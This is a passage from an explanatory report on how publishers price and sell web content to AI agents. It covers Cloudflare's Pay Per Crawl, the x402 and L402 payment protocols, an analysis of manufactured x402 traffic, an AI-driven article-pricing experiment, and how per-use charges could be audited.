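| 401 | The license token is missing, invalid or expired | The signature is invalid, expired or a repeat |
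| 402 | The client has no license or hasn't paid | The client must pay; the response gives the price and terms |
| 403 | The license prohibits the requested use | The terms refuse the request, or a protected path requires a signature |

An agent that supports both systems can't choose its next step from a 401 status code alone. It should apply for a license if the site uses RSL, but sign the request again if the site uses terms.txt.

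In Chowdhury's tests, handling a signed request took 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds longer than serving the page with no checks. The low figure covers only checking the operator's signature. Reading the declared purpose, applying the terms, and issuing and logging a receipt brought the total to 0.34 milliseconds. A delegation token raised it to 0.49 and a payment voucher to 0.65. Refusing an unpaid request with a 402 took 0.37 milliseconds, so an attacker who floods the server with unpaid requests uses less server time per request than a paying customer does.

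These delays are too short for a person waiting for an answer to notice. The load on the server may matter more. A single processor core handled about 1,400 paid requests per second, less than a tenth of its rate without checks. The tests also leave out the extra load on sites that use a content delivery network. Because each receipt belongs to one operator, Chowdhury marks these responses as private, so the network can't save one copy and serve it to everyone. The newspaper's own server could then have to handle many more requests for a popular story.

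Chowdhury wrote the prototype, about 600 lines of code, and tested it on one machine with requests signed in advance. The tests show that the checks require little computation. They don't show whether any operator would sign or pay, and Chowdhury leaves trials with real traffic to later work. He argues that every existing system that enforces access depends on a proxy, such as a content delivery network, but his comparison omits RSL, whose specification lets a site's own server check license tokens. A clearer advantage of terms.txt is that each request contains a signed purpose, whereas an RSL request contains only a token.

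### Adoption and Cloudflare's defaults

Few news publishers have adopted RSL. *RSL — License*, a count by the press-standards body IPTC, found a `License:` line in the robots.txt files of 2 out of 502 publishers, *Bild* and *The Guardian*. The count misses sites that attach a license in another way, and it doesn't show whether either newspaper refuses unlicensed crawlers.

Content Signals spread much faster because Cloudflare added them to files it already managed. Stan Ventures, a search marketing firm, reported at launch that more than 3.8 million domains used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt. By default, those files allowed search, refused training and left AI input blank. The domain count doesn't measure how many owners had thought about AI training, so an operator could fairly ask whether these defaults express the owner's wishes or Cloudflare's.

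Many owners of small sites never open these settings, so the default becomes their terms. In July, Lee and Becker announced that from September 15, 2026, new Cloudflare domains would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads while allowing search. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that the rule would also cover every free customer who had never changed the settings. Under that plan, a newspaper that joined Cloudflare in late September and changed nothing would have refused the assistant's request for the tram story if the page carried ads.

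Cloudflare revised the defaults before they took effect. In *Say it once*, Lee (2026) explained on August 21 that new customers can tick a box stating that they earn money from pages with ads. If they tick it, Cloudflare sets training to "Disallow"; if they don't, it adds no restrictions. The same inattentive newspaper would now admit both the assistant and training crawlers without charging either. PPC Land still listed the July block as due on September 15, but it can't apply to customers who leave the box unticked. Lee mentions no default block on agents for those who tick it.

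"Disallow" works as a preference for some crawlers and as access control for others. Cloudflare writes a site's objection to training into robots.txt and blocks crawlers that combine search with training unless they meet four conditions. Their operators must respect the objection, let sites opt out of AI summaries, report which pages were available for training along with figures on search results, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

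The third condition is the most demanding. PPC Land found in August that no major operator provided page-by-page reports on training. In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Bing's support for the objection was still pending, as Southern noted, so Microsoft joined before its crawler met even the first condition. Google began offering an opt-out from AI summaries in June, on the day Britain's competition authority imposed its first binding rules on how the company treats publishers. The regulator probably deserves more credit for that change than Cloudflare, which announced its conditions eleven weeks later.

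New customers also get Bot Preference Sync, which keeps robots.txt consistent with their choices for search, agents and training. Lee explains that some crawlers use a mismatch between the file and the site's actual blocks as a reason to ignore the file. Cloudflare updates the list of crawlers as new ones appear, so the site owner doesn't have to track them.

However, the automatic list can conflict with a license. Suppose the newspaper disallows training in general but has sold one AI company the right to train on its archive. The sync applies rules by category, not by company, so the file may disallow the licensed company's crawler. To honor the contract, the newspaper has to turn off the sync and write the exception by hand.

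## Offering and accepting a price over HTTP

Once the agent has read the newspaper's terms, it has to pay the one-cent price, but the fee for an ordinary card payment would be about thirty times that. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments as 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, and the fixed 30 cents makes a one-cent sale pointless. Two systems that sell at posted prices avoid paying this fee on every article. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl adds up many small purchases and charges the buyer's card once. x402, an open protocol begun by Coinbase, replaces the card with digital dollars that cost a fraction of a cent to transfer.

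### The long wait for small payments

The HTTP standard has included code 402 since the 1990s, but only as a code reserved for future use (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025, *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*). Several companies tried to build systems for small online payments anyway. DigiCash, which offered electronic cash for online purchases, filed for bankruptcy in 1998. Fees were part of the problem, but the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in the 1990s that deciding whether a page is worth a cent also takes mental effort worth more than a cent. Cheaper payment processing would not reduce that effort. Lohe (2026) argues in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that agents do help, because one agent can make thousands of tiny payments that a person could not reasonably approve one by one.

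Deciding whether to buy an article costs money even when software does it. If a language model costs $3 per million input tokens and the agent rereads 10,000 tokens of its task to judge whether the tram story is worth buying, that judgment costs three cents, three times the price of the article. The operator can instead set a fixed rule, such as paying up to two cents an article and a dollar a day, which costs almost nothing to run but doesn't account for whether an article is useful.

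The principal also has to trust the agent with money. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes approval steps in digital wallets as the remaining obstacle, since an agent can propose a payment but a person may still have to confirm it. Szabo's problem returns if someone has to confirm a one-cent purchase. The case for agents is strongest where a person can approve a one-dollar budget once instead of approving a hundred one-cent purchases. It is weaker where quality varies a lot, because someone then has to check what the agent bought.

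### Pay Per Crawl

Before the assistant can buy anything through Pay Per Crawl, its operator has to open a Cloudflare account, register the directory that holds its public keys and connect a means of payment through Stripe. The agent then requests the tram story with the three Web Bot Auth headers that identify its operator. It hasn't mentioned a price, so Cloudflare withholds the article and replies:

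```
HTTP/2 402
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

To accept, the agent repeats the signed request and adds `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`. The amounts match, so Cloudflare delivers the article along with a record of the charge:

```
HTTP/2 200
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* strongly recommends that operators save these charge records, which give them their own account of the bill.

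The agent can also skip the first exchange by stating its maximum price at the start, for example `crawler-max-price: USD 0.02`. The agent then gets the article for the posted price of one cent, or a 402 if the posted price is above its maximum (Cloudflare, *Introducing pay per crawl*, 2025).

A request can contain an exact price or a ceiling, but not both, and the choice matters when a price changes. Suppose the newspaper raises its price to two cents just after quoting the agent one cent. If the agent sends an exact price of one cent, it owes nothing and gets another 402 with the new price and the error code `InvalidCrawlerExactPrice`. If it sends a ceiling of two cents, it gets the article and pays two cents. The ceiling saves a round trip but reveals what the agent would pay, which a seller could exploit.

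In its first months, Pay Per Crawl did not require the operator's signature to cover the price header. Anyone able to alter the request in transit could have raised the maximum price from two cents to two dollars without invalidating the signature. A December 2025 update, described in Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025), required operators to sign the price as well. The update also gave verified crawlers a list of the sites that charge, so they no longer have to discover them through refused requests. Site owners can now make selected pages free, such as the home page. Robots.txt and the site map are always free, so agents can read a site's preferences without paying.

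Cloudflare records a charge only when a signed request with a price header gets a successful response. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, every new fetch of the same page costs the full price again. An agent that checks the tram story for updates every hour would therefore spend 24 cents a day. Cloudflare leaves it to the operator to track this spending and set a limit.

Allen, Whiteside and colleagues explain in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that operators in the trial pay a single amount by card or bank account at the end of each day. Cloudflare then passes the earnings on to the sites. If the assistant buys 1,000 one-cent articles from a hundred newspapers in a day, the card fee on the $10 total is 59 cents, or 5.9 percent, at Stripe's standard rate. Paying for each article separately by card would have cost about $300 in fees.

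Cloudflare acts as the merchant of record, the company that formally makes the sale and takes the buyer's payment. The newspaper and the operator therefore each need an account with Cloudflare, but not with each other. An operator without a Cloudflare account receives a 402 response and has no way to pay. Cloudflare describes this as functionally equivalent to a block, with the added hint that a paid relationship is possible.

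### x402

x402 is meant for buyers and sellers who have no account in common. It mostly uses a stablecoin, a token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Ownership of the tokens is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The usual combination is USDC, a stablecoin from the company Circle, on Base, a blockchain from Coinbase. The agent needs a wallet, which is a key pair that controls some USDC.

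The header names below come from Cloudflare's *x402*; earlier versions of the protocol used different ones.

1. The agent requests the tram story.
2. The newspaper's server returns a 402. Its `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header contains the price, the token, the blockchain and the newspaper's wallet address, in encoded form.
3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer one cent and repeats the request with the authorization in the `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header.
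4. The server sends the authorization to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the signature, the amount and the recipient.
5. The server prepares the article and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, known as gas.
6. The server delivers the article with a `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header that confirms the settlement.

The server can do the facilitator's work itself, but it then needs its own connection to the blockchain. Adapted from an example by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, the agent's authorization for one cent looks like this:

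```json
{
  "from": "the agent's wallet address",
  "to": "the newspaper's wallet address",
  "value": 10000,
  "validAfter": 1768841386,
  "validBefore": 1768841492,
  "nonce": "a random value"
}
```

The amount is in millionths of a dollar, so 10,000 means one cent. The facilitator can submit the transfer only in the 106 seconds between the two times. The nonce prevents a second transfer under the same authorization. Because the agent signs the amount and the recipient, the facilitator can move the money without holding it.

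The authorization doesn't identify the article. Anyone can see on the blockchain that one wallet paid another a cent, but not what the payer received for it, if anything. This makes disputes harder to resolve and limits what researchers can learn from payment data.

Wang and colleagues compare verification and settlement to the two stages of a card purchase, in which the bank first puts a hold on the money and the shop collects it later. With a card, the bank guarantees the held money and the customer can dispute the charge. x402 has no such guarantee before settlement and no way to reverse a payment afterward. Some servers release content after verification and risk not being paid. Others wait for settlement, so the client may pay for content it never receives.

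Settlement on a blockchain costs far less than 30 cents, but it isn't negligible for a one-cent article. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate that gas for 136.7 million settlements on Base cost about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, is about $143,000, or a tenth of a cent each. Wang and colleagues counted just over $202,000 in gas and fees for some 119 million transactions on Base and Solana, or about 0.17 cents each. Gas would take 10 to 26 percent of the newspaper's cent if the newspaper had to pay it, but so far facilitators have mostly absorbed the cost. On these figures, a daily card bill is the cheaper way to pay for 1,000 articles.

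Allen and colleagues proposed a "deferred" scheme that would add daily billing to x402. The server's 402 response would include an identifier and a link to the terms. The agent would sign a commitment to pay with its Web Bot Auth key, get the article, and settle later by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. Cloudflare intended to use this scheme in Pay Per Crawl, but its x402 documentation still lists only two schemes: "exact", which transfers a fixed amount, and "upto", in which the buyer authorizes a maximum and the server charges for what the buyer consumed. "Upto" would suit an AI service that bills by the length of its answer, but hardly anyone uses it. Ling and colleagues found 259 services that advertised "upto", and 185 of them belonged to one wallet that had never settled a payment.

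### L402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

L402, an earlier system built on code 402, uses the Lightning Network, which lets two parties exchange many small Bitcoin payments and record only the final balance on the main blockchain. This avoids a blockchain fee for every article. Vaziry and colleagues explain that L402 pairs the payment with a "macaroon", a credential like a web cookie that can include conditions on its use. A newspaper could issue one that is valid for an hour. In x402, the signed payment itself grants access, but only for a single request. L402's drawback is that both sides have to use Lightning, whereas an x402 seller can choose among many tokens and blockchains.

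The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and Tempo Labs, accepts cards and Lightning as well as stablecoins. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* says it follows the same sequence as x402, with a price in the 402 response and proof of payment in the next request. MPP uses HTTP's existing authentication headers, and its developers are taking it through the IETF's standards process. Card payments still incur the 30-cent fee, so the important feature for cheap articles is the "session", in which an agent pays as it goes at a cost of less than a cent. MPP software can also pay x402 sellers, so the assistant's operator could adopt MPP without losing access to sites that offer only x402.

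### No way to make a counteroffer

Pay Per Crawl reaches the third grade of negotiation because the agent can state a price ceiling. x402's "exact" scheme is at the second grade, the posted price. The agent's software may have a ceiling and reject anything above it, but it never sends that number to the server. An x402 response can list several tokens and blockchains, which lets the agent choose how to pay but not influence the price.

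Neither system allows a sale at half a cent when the posted price is one cent, even if both sides would accept it. Under Pay Per Crawl, an agent that sets a half-cent ceiling gets another 402 response with the same one-cent price. The agent may not be able to state that ceiling at all, since Cloudflare's examples give prices to two decimal places. Under x402, the agent could sign an authorization for half a cent, but the facilitator should reject it as too small. Nothing in either system would cause the newspaper's server to treat the request as an offer instead of a mistake.

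If a server responded to each failed purchase with another 402 at a lower price until the agent paid, it would be lowering its price without learning anything about the agent's limit, and agents would soon learn to wait for a lower price. Neither system lets an agent propose other terms, such as a bulk discount. The deferred scheme would allow for licenses that the two companies had negotiated in advance, but people would still negotiate those elsewhere.

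### How much agents pay

Pay Per Crawl charges go through Cloudflare's own billing, so outsiders can't count them. x402 settlements appear on public blockchains. Between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million. They counted another 49.5 million on Solana with a looser method.

A few companies handle nearly all of this traffic. The largest facilitator on Base relayed 64 percent of settlements there, and the largest on Solana relayed 68 percent. The concentration on Base is easy to miss because facilitators there spread their transfers over 129 addresses that look like competing firms. Wang and colleagues found that 15 facilitators accounted for 99 percent of x402 transactions.

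A payment only shows demand if buyer and seller are different parties. Ling and colleagues tested this by tracing where each wallet's money came from and where it went next. They grouped wallets mainly by whether the same source had funded them, then sorted the settlements on Base into three classes:

| Class | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
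| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious settlements came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The largest internal group belonged to a service named lnpay. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98 percent of the money back to the original funder.

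This cost little because facilitators paid the gas, and it could be worthwhile because public rankings list services by number of transactions. But an internal payment can be genuine. A company that manages wallets for many real customers would fund them all from one account, so its payments could look much the same. Ling and colleagues therefore treat only the fictitious class as proven to be manufactured.

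Genuine spending over the nine months was between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is what unconnected payers sent to services listed in Coinbase's public catalog, and the upper figure includes everything that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious. The true amount is probably in the lower part of that range, because $7.4 million of the upper figure is internal payments. A statistical model also found that 88 percent of payers in the unattributed class behaved like manufactured ones, though the people who labeled its training data may have mistaken ordinary automation for fakery.

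Human users, or tasks that people start, probably account for some of the catalog payments. Wallets that paid catalog services had a clear daily rhythm, while those in the fictitious class paid at nearly the same rate day and night. But the catalog's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 distinct recipients, and just 249 of those had ever earned $10.

Use fell sharply after late 2025. On Base, Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million settlements in November and 43.0 million in December, then an average of about 145,500 a day (roughly 4.4 million a month) from January to June. The steepest lasting decline began on January 1, the day the dominant facilitator started charging a fee per settlement. Several large operators also wound down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. The number of distinct payers had been falling since October, even while settlements rose sharply, and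 went from 175,000 that month to under 15,000 in January.

Figures from the analytics firm Artemis also show a decline, but reports citing them differ on the number of transactions. CryptoSlate reports that monthly value fell 77 percent, from $5.15 million in November to $1.19 million in May 2026, and that transactions peaked at 4.85 million in December. BeInCrypto, also citing Artemis, gives an average of 731,000 transactions a day for December, or about 23 million for the month, and 57,000 a day for February. The lower December count may exclude suspicious transactions that the higher one includes. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis classified an average of 64 percent of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November and early February. Others can't check that share because Artemis doesn't publish its detailed method, but the figure supports the broad conclusion that most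 of the traffic was not ordinary trade.

The number of payments has since recovered somewhat. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million settlements on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,000 in total, or 5.5 cents each on average. The 84,314 sellers took in less than $8 each on average. The researchers conclude that x402 has established an active payment market, but the count is weak evidence for this because their method doesn't check whether buyers and sellers are connected.

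Payments for web pages through x402 are probably very small, although none of these studies separates articles from other purchases, and the blockchain record can't be used to separate them. Even the $188,000 includes payments for data feeds, computing and APIs, the interfaces through which programs use one another's services. That total averages about $670 a day for everything in the catalog. News sites could be selling articles outside the catalog, but CryptoSlate's account of what agents buy mentions only APIs, data and compute.

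### Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway

Cloudflare is building x402 into its network. Lohe announced the Monetization Gateway on July 1, 2026 and opened a waiting list. The gateway is meant to let any Cloudflare customer charge for web pages, datasets, APIs and tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026) reports that Amazon had released the same capability for general use two weeks earlier, in its content delivery network and web firewall.

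The gateway entered a closed beta on September 30, 2026. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, it is open to eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, and payments settle in USDC on Base. Cloudflare quotes the price and delivers the content only after the payment clears, so the newspaper wouldn't have to release the tram story on a signature alone. Lohe told Grigera Naón that Cloudflare plans to make the gateway widely available by early 2027.

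The first sellers named in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) are Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, Ceramic.ai and the investor network Stocktwits. They sell tokens, APIs and tools rather than news articles. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes a separate product for publishers, Pay Per Use, which Cloudflare moved into beta at about the same time. It pays publishers when buyers report having used their content.

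Buyers need a funded wallet before they can use the gateway, and most assistants' users don't have one. Cloudflare has announced wallets that let a customer create a separate virtual wallet for each agent. In August it introduced cloudflare.pay, which lets an agent prove that it acts for a user and spend from that user's linked wallet. A person who puts one dollar in the assistant's wallet can lose at most that dollar on a badly chosen article, but the assistant still has to judge whether the tram story is worth a cent.

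## What is being priced

The newspaper and the assistant's operator can agree on one cent for the tram story and still disagree about what the cent buys. It may pay for one delivery of the story, after which the operator can reuse its copy, or the operator may owe another cent each time an answer draws on the story. The choice affects how much the newspaper earns and which side has to trust the other's count.

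### Four units of sale

Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes Pay Per Crawl as payment every time a crawler accesses a site's content, so the unit being priced is the fetch. A site can instead charge per use, each time an AI answer draws on an article. It can also sell a period of access, such as a month of unlimited fetches for a fixed sum, or the right to train a model on the text. A model trained on the text may benefit from it for years without another fetch.

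Suppose the assistant fetches the tram story once, keeps a copy and cites it in 1,000 answers. The table shows what the newspaper would earn at invented prices. The last column gives the opposite case, in which a crawler fetches the story 1,000 times and no answer uses it.

| Unit of sale | Price | 1 fetch, 1,000 answers | 1,000 fetches, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 1 cent | $0.01 | $10.00 |
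| Use in an answer | 0.1 cents | $1.00 | nothing |
| Month of access to the whole site | $20 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Right to train on this article | 5 cents, once | $0.05 | $0.05 |

At these prices, the newspaper earns more by charging per use than per fetch once each fetch serves more than ten answers. If both sides knew that the story would serve 1,000 answers, the newspaper could charge a dollar for the fetch. But neither side knows, and a one-dollar fetch would drive away an operator that needs the story for a single answer. Charging per fetch makes the operator bear the risk that the page turns out to be useless, while charging per use shifts that risk to the newspaper, which has to pay its reporter whether or not the page is used.

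The unit also changes what the operator does with the article. If it pays per fetch, it saves money by storing a copy. If it pays per use, it has a reason to prefer a free source that is almost as good. A monthly fee avoids both effects, because another fetch or answer costs nothing.

The newspaper could try to require a fetch for each use by forbidding storage, as the "immediate" level in Cloudflare's Content Signals does. A thousand answers would then take a thousand fetches and cost $10. However, the newspaper can't see whether the operator has kept a copy.

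Another weakness of charging per fetch is that publishers lose income when crawlers skip unchanged pages. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy reports Cloudflare data suggesting that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare is testing signals that would tell crawlers to skip such pages, and Southern reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said OpenAI already pays for hints about when pages change. These hints save work for both sides' machines, but if half of a newspaper's paid fetches were for unchanged pages, perfect hints would halve its income from fetches.

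Training rights are hard to price per use, because no fetch or citation shows when a model benefits from an article. Companies usually settle them in a contract. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide from Prebid, an organization known for its ad-auction software. The guide puts the reported agreement between OpenAI and News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. At Pay Per Crawl's minimum price of $0.001 per fetch, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to earn as much, before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share.

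Few publishers can expect a contract like that. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, suspects that the large deals are slowing down, and argues that AI companies should pay for the library behind their answers as well as for the articles that appear in them. A fee for the library makes economic sense because an assistant that can search ten thousand local stories is more useful than one limited to the hundred it will cite this month, and nobody can pick out that hundred in advance. A high enough use price could bring in the same total, but only the publishers of the cited articles would receive it. A fee for a period of access would also pay publishers whose articles were available but not cited.

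### Why one price loses money

Articles differ in value, so a newspaper that charges the same for all of them loses revenue. Suppose agents request ten articles once each, and eight are worth 1 cent to a buyer and two are worth 10 cents. At a price of 1 cent, all ten sell, for 10 cents. At 10 cents, only the two valuable ones sell, for 20 cents. Any price in between sells the same two articles for less, so 20 cents is the most the newspaper can earn with a single price. With two prices, it sells everything and earns 8 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 28 cents.

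In this example, the extra 8 cents come from articles that would otherwise have gone unsold, so the buyer is no worse off. In other cases, charging two prices does leave the buyer worse off. If 19 articles are worth 1 cent each and one is worth 10, the best single price is 1 cent, which again earns 20 cents. Two prices earn 29 cents, but the buyer pays the extra 9 cents for the same 20 articles.

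A license for all ten articles at 28 cents would earn as much as charging the two prices, and the newspaper wouldn't need to know which two articles are valuable. Selling access to a whole archive has this advantage only if buyers want roughly the same bundle, because an assistant that needs one article about a tram won't pay 28 cents for ten. To sell articles one at a time, the newspaper has to find out which ones are worth more.

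Auctions could in principle reveal this, but they depend on scarcity, as Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026) point out in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*. Advertisers bid against each other because only one of them can have a given slot. Any number of crawlers can read the tram story, so none has to outbid another. A publisher could create scarcity by selling exclusive rights, but it would then give up its other buyers.

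### A pricing agent that reads the articles

Archer and colleagues built a pricing agent called the LM Tree. It sorts a publisher's library into groups with different prices, using only the text of the articles and a record of which offers ended in a sale:

1. The agent starts with a broad group, such as all product reviews, and tries several prices on it. For each price, it multiplies the price by the share of requests that end in a sale, then picks the price with the highest result.
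2. It collects articles that sold at the higher test prices and articles that sold at the lower ones. A language model reads samples of both and proposes a feature that separates them, such as a mention of a high-end graphics card.
3. A second language model checks every article in the group for that feature, which divides the group in two.
4. The agent tries out prices again in each half. It keeps the division if the best prices differ and discards it if they are the same.
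5. It repeats the process in each new group until it finds no useful division or reaches a set depth.

The language models process the articles in advance, so when a crawler requests one, the server only looks up the article's group and returns the posted price. The method would therefore suit Pay Per Crawl, which now lets publishers vary the price by content, according to the Prebid guide.

Archer and colleagues tested the LM Tree on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site, of which 1,624 were long reviews and the rest short news items. They generated nine buyer requests for each article, or 80,451 in total. The pricing policies learned from 7,210 articles, and the researchers then applied the learned prices to the other 1,729:

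| Policy | Learned prices | Test revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everything | 5.5 cents | $160 |
| One price per format | News 2.8 cents, reviews 26.3 cents | $179 |
| One price for each of eight editorial categories | From 2.8 to 26.3 cents | $189 |
| LM Tree | News 1.9 or 2.3 cents, reviews 8.1 or 14.8 cents | $264 |

With only four prices, the LM Tree earned 65 percent more than the single price and 40 percent more than pricing by the site's own categories. Reviews that mentioned high-end graphics cards cost more than other reviews, and news about products worth at least $1,000 cost slightly more than other news. Revenue per request rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 cents.

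However, HardwareLuxx doesn't charge crawlers, so Archer and colleagues had to assume what each article was worth. They multiplied the number of times AI crawlers had viewed it in 30 days by $0.004, chosen so that the median article would be worth 2 cents. The percentage gains depend on the assumption that an article with ten times the views is worth ten times as much per request. They depend little on the multiplier, because changing it would change all four hypothetical revenues by about the same proportion.

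The view counts are equally consistent with popular articles being fetched more often but worth no more per fetch. In the simulation, an article with 50 views is worth 20 cents, one with 5 views is worth 2 cents, and each receives nine requests. But every fetch of either article may be worth 2 cents, with crawlers fetching the popular one ten times as often. A single price of 2 cents would then capture the full value of both, and sorting the library would add nothing. Views also may not measure demand very well, because bots often fetch unchanged pages again. Across the site's archive, Huawei's PetalBot made two-thirds of the requests that Archer and colleagues list for five AI crawlers, so the assumed values may largely reflect one company's crawling schedule.

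Part of the gain probably also comes from a better price search rather than from reading the articles. The policy with one price per format charged 26.3 cents for reviews, well above both of the LM Tree's review prices. The best common price for two groups normally lies between their separate best prices, so 26.3 cents was probably too high. After each division, the LM Tree gets another round of price tests centered on the best price so far. A fairer comparison would give the simpler policies the same extra rounds.

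The simulated buyers accept any price up to the value assigned to them. A real operator might refuse a fair price to teach the seller to lower it, or take the same news from another site. The simulation also has only one seller, so it can't show whether competing pricing agents would undercut each other or settle on high prices. The study makes a good case that article text can reveal differences a site's categories miss, but it doesn't show that a publisher would earn 65 percent more.

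Prices could also depend on which crawler makes the request. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, sent 85 percent of its requests at HardwareLuxx to news items, while OpenAI's search crawler sent 73 percent to reviews. Archer and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of pricing, since servers can identify crawlers. If the price depended on a crawler's declared purpose, though, operators would again have a reason to misstate that purpose.

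### Pay Per Use

Cloudflare now offers publishers a way to charge for use. Conroy argued for the change in July 2026, calling crawling "a crude measure of value", and Pay Per Use entered beta on September 30. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), each AI company declares its own uses, while Cloudflare handles billing, pays the publishers and provides the reports.

The July announcement named two partners with different arrangements. Ceramic.ai, a search company, lets publishers opt in to being paid when their content appears in its search results. You.com lets agents buy a particular piece of premium content when they need it, which is closer to paying for a fetch. Under Ceramic's model, the newspaper would earn money if the tram story appeared in the results, even if the assistant answered from another source, so content can count as "used" without contributing to an answer.

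Pay Per Use also has the AI company post the price, which the publisher did under Pay Per Crawl. In the July trials, AI companies brought their own payment models and publishers decided whether to join. PPC Land noted at the time that Cloudflare didn't set the rates and had disclosed no prices for either partner. The announcement describes no way for a publisher to make a counteroffer.

Google is testing a similar approach without an intermediary. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google's pilot pays publishers when Google judges that their content contributed "significantly" to an answer in Gemini or its AI search features. Google had approached at least dozens of publishers by September, and small and mid-sized ones showed the most interest. Participants see a monthly sum in their Search Console dashboard, but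 Google doesn't explain how it calculated the sum. If a newspaper's sum falls from $40 to $20, the newspaper can't tell whether fewer answers used its articles, Google lowered the rate, or Google became stricter about what counts as significant.

Publishers can also sell as a group. Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026 (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective offers to pay publishers for content that AI search uses, so it too needs a way to count uses.

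### What an audit can check

The newspaper can check charges for fetches itself because, as Rijo notes, each one matches a request in the publisher's own logs. When the charge is per use, the count comes from the company that has to pay. If the assistant uses the tram story 1,000 times at 0.1 cents per use and the company reports 700 uses, the newspaper loses 30 cents and sees nothing wrong. Its fetch logs don't help, because a single stored copy can serve any number of answers.

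An auditor can find some omissions by asking test questions. The auditor asks the assistant about the council vote, notes each answer that cites the newspaper, and later looks for those answers in the operator's report. If the operator leaves out 30 percent of uses at random, checking ten such answers gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one gap. If it leaves out 5 percent, the auditor needs 59 answers for a 95 percent chance. The test works only if the operator cannot recognize the auditor and its report lists individual uses. Ceramic's reports, as Conroy describes them, give publishers the top queries, the page and snippet shown, and the average ranking. A test question asked only once would probably not be among the top queries.

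Uses without a citation are harder to find. If an answer repeats a quotation that only the newspaper published, the assistant must have got it from the article, directly or through someone who copied it. Most facts about a council vote appear in several places, so including them in an answer doesn't show which source the assistant used.

An auditor with access to the operator's systems can compare the report with internal records of which pages the software retrieved for each answer, and check that the operator applied the agreed rate. Even if the report matches the records, the auditor still needs some assurance that the records are complete.

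Even complete records don't settle how much an article contributed. If the assistant reads twelve pages about the tram and bases its answer mainly on two, the records show twelve retrievals. The contract could count these as twelve uses, two uses, or one use per citation. An auditor can check whether the operator followed its own rule for counting uses, but not whether the rule is fair. Tobitt (2026), in *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content*, reports that a publisher coalition called SPUR has proposed shared terms for these events. Shared terms would make companies' reports comparable, though a company could still report false numbers.

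Revenue sharing, another model in the Prebid guide, gives an AI company less reason to undercount usage. If the company pays publishers a fixed share of its revenue, undercounting one newspaper's usage only moves money to the others. The company can still understate the revenue or favor certain publishers, so an auditor would have to check its accounts as well as its usage records.

### When the seller's work is hidden

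Under Pay Per Use the seller can't see what the buyer does with the content. The reverse problem arises when a site sells computed answers instead of articles. Suppose the newspaper uses a language model to answer agents' questions about its archive. Before replying, the model may generate thousands of "thinking" tokens, units of text that the newspaper pays for but the agent never receives. If the price depends only on the visible reply, an agent can submit a question that requires many thinking tokens but produces a two-sentence reply.

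Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, prove that no such price can be both fair to honest buyers and safe for the seller. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The price *P* depends only on the visible reply.
- Hidden tokens cost the seller as much as visible ones.
- For some question, the model can reach the same visible reply with very different amounts of hidden work, at a lowest cost *L* and a highest cost *H*.
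- *H* is at least 1 + *Θ* times *L*, where *Θ* is the largest ratio of hidden to visible tokens that the question can produce.

An honest buyer whose question took the least work overpays by a factor of *P*/*L*. A buyer who triggered the most work costs the seller *H*/*P* times what it paid. When these factors are multiplied, the price cancels out:

(*P*/*L*) × (*H*/*P*) = *H*/*L* ≥ 1 + *Θ*.

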